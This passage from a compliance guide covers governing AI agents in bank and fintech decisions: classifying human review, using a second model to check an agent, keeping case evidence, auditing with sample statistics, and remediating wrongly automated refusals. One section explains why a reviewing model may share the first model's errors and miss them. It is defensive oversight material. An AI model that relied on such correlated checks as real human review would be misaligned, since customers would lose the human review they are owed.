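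These accounts come from firms and suppliers with an interest in presenting the agents well. In American Banker's *AI beats humans at transaction monitoring, Revolut US CEO says*, for example, the executive gives no figures. There is also little independent evidence. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a test that ran an agent on 500 card fraud investigations and focused on evidence recovery, logical consistency and computing use. The review found that such evaluations mostly leave out tests with people. A firm therefore has to use planted errors and blind decisions to measure for itself how often the person who signs catches the agent's mistakes.

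### When one model reviews another

Some banks are testing AI as a check on other AI. The Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating AI innovation* describes Hong Kong trials in which AI checks the quality of AI-generated output. In August 2026 the HKMA and other regulators selected 36 more projects at 30 institutions. *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* says these projects will examine how AI can oversee the actions of other AI.

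Having a second model approve a decision is not human review, because no person considers the case. The person who wrote the second model's instructions never saw the customer's file. If an agent proposes refusing a refund and a second model approves the refusal before it goes out, the decision is fully automated, and adding more models to the chain doesn't change that.

If the second model sends disagreements to a person, the firm needs two entries. The cases on which the models agree are fully automated, and the others are recommendation-only if the person really decides them. The person should be able to open the original records, because a summary of several agents' findings may repeat an error the first agent made. If a law or policy requires human review, a person also has to consider the cases on which the models agree.

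The second model may also catch fewer errors than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing a different kind of model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors. Neither study tested refund claims, but the same problem could arise there.

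If an agent wrongly proposes refusing 200 claims, a second model that catches 80% of those errors leaves 40 wrongful refusals. If the second model misreads the same kinds of customer statement as the agent and so catches only 30%, 140 remain. The second model may still be worth using. The firm should list it in the register under the software used.

### Evidence to keep for each case

An auditor can establish who decided a case only if the firm saved the evidence at the time.

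| Evidence | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | The original score, flag or proposal, before anyone edited it |
| Software version | The model, instructions, rules and thresholds that ran on this case |
| What the reviewer saw | A copy of the screen or report, and a list of the documents they opened |
| Time | When the case arrived, when the reviewer opened it, when they decided and when the outcome took effect |
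| Decision | The outcome, and the person or program that determined it |
| Reason | The reviewer's own reason, stored separately from text that software wrote |

The software version can differ between two cases on the same afternoon. Stripe's system can switch to another model automatically if the usual one fails or runs short of capacity. A log that records only the intended model would then be wrong for some cases.

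Stripe can retrieve the full agent log for every past run, and OnePay's logs show which data the agent used, what analysis it ran and how it reasoned. These logs are valuable, but the firm also has to record the reviewer's work. Otherwise it will know who made the decision but not how they reached it.

### Auditing the register

An audit compares the register with what happened to real customers. It has five steps:

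1. Draw a random sample from all the outcomes that customers received in the period, using payment, account and message records. A sample from the case tool would miss decisions that never reached it.
2. Give the sample to staff who don't run the process, and don't show them the recorded classes.
3. For each case, work out when the outcome took effect, who or what determined it, and what any reviewer saw and did beforehand.
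4. Compare the result with the register as it stood on that date, which means keeping old versions of each entry.
5. Count every difference as a misclassification, including cases that staff can't explain.

Suppose staff check 300 cases and find no misclassification. As with the sample of closed alerts, a true rate of 1% would produce this result about one time in twenty, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. That upper limit rises to about 1.6% if staff find one misclassification and about 2.6% if they find three.

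At 20 minutes a case, the audit takes 100 hours. Its result applies only to the period and outcomes that staff sampled. Even a rate below 1% can involve many people, since 1% of 200,000 monthly decisions is 2,000.

#### Rare and severe decisions

Suppose 120 of those 200,000 decisions are account closures. A random sample of 300 has about an 84% chance of containing none of them. An audit that found no errors in the sample would therefore provide almost no evidence about closures, and software could be closing all 120 accounts without a person involved.

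Closures therefore need a separate sample, and with only 120 of them, staff can check them all. Checking half would save 20 hours, but if one closure were misclassified, staff would have an even chance of missing it. Long freezes and confirmed sanctions matches should be checked the same way. A firm should also take an extra sample after any event in the trigger table, because an annual audit could find any resulting misclassification eleven months late.

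### Correcting a mismatch

If a decision lacks the human review that a law or policy requires, the firm should first stop it from taking effect until a person has reviewed it. The firm can do this without turning off the software. A lender, for example, can keep scoring applications and hold the refusals for a reviewer. Ending automatic fraud holds could cost customers their savings, so the firm might restrict the holds instead, for example by shortening them while it recruits reviewers.

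The next step is to find everyone affected. An audit sample may contain two refusals from a queue timeout, but everyone the timeout has refused since it began is affected. Staff need the date the setting changed, which is often earlier than the date somebody noticed. They then search the logs from that date for every case that took the same route, including those of customers who have since left.

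The firm should offer reconsideration to all of these customers without waiting for them to complain. Suppose the timeout refused 6,000 applicants over three months. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 2,000 hours, so the firm should start with customers who can't access their money, followed by those whose losses are still growing. If possible, the reviewer should decide without seeing the earlier recommendation. The firm should also consider reimbursing customers for fees and other losses that a wrong outcome caused.

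Some customers will also need a corrected notice, for example if their letter gave an underwriter's reasons for a refusal that software made. The new notice should explain how the firm made the decision, give the actual reasons and tell the customer how to challenge it. If the case involves suspected money laundering, the legal team should check the wording first to avoid tipping off the customer. The legal team should also decide whether the firm has to inform a regulator.

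Misclassifying a decision can require corrections even if the law allows full automation. In the UK, a firm that wrongly believed its analysts were making the decisions may not have given customers the information and rights that go with a significant automated decision. It can keep the automation, but it should add those safeguards and contact the customers who missed them.

Before closing the matter, staff should find out why no trigger caught the change and look for the same fault elsewhere. An engineer who set a four-hour limit on one queue may have copied it to others.
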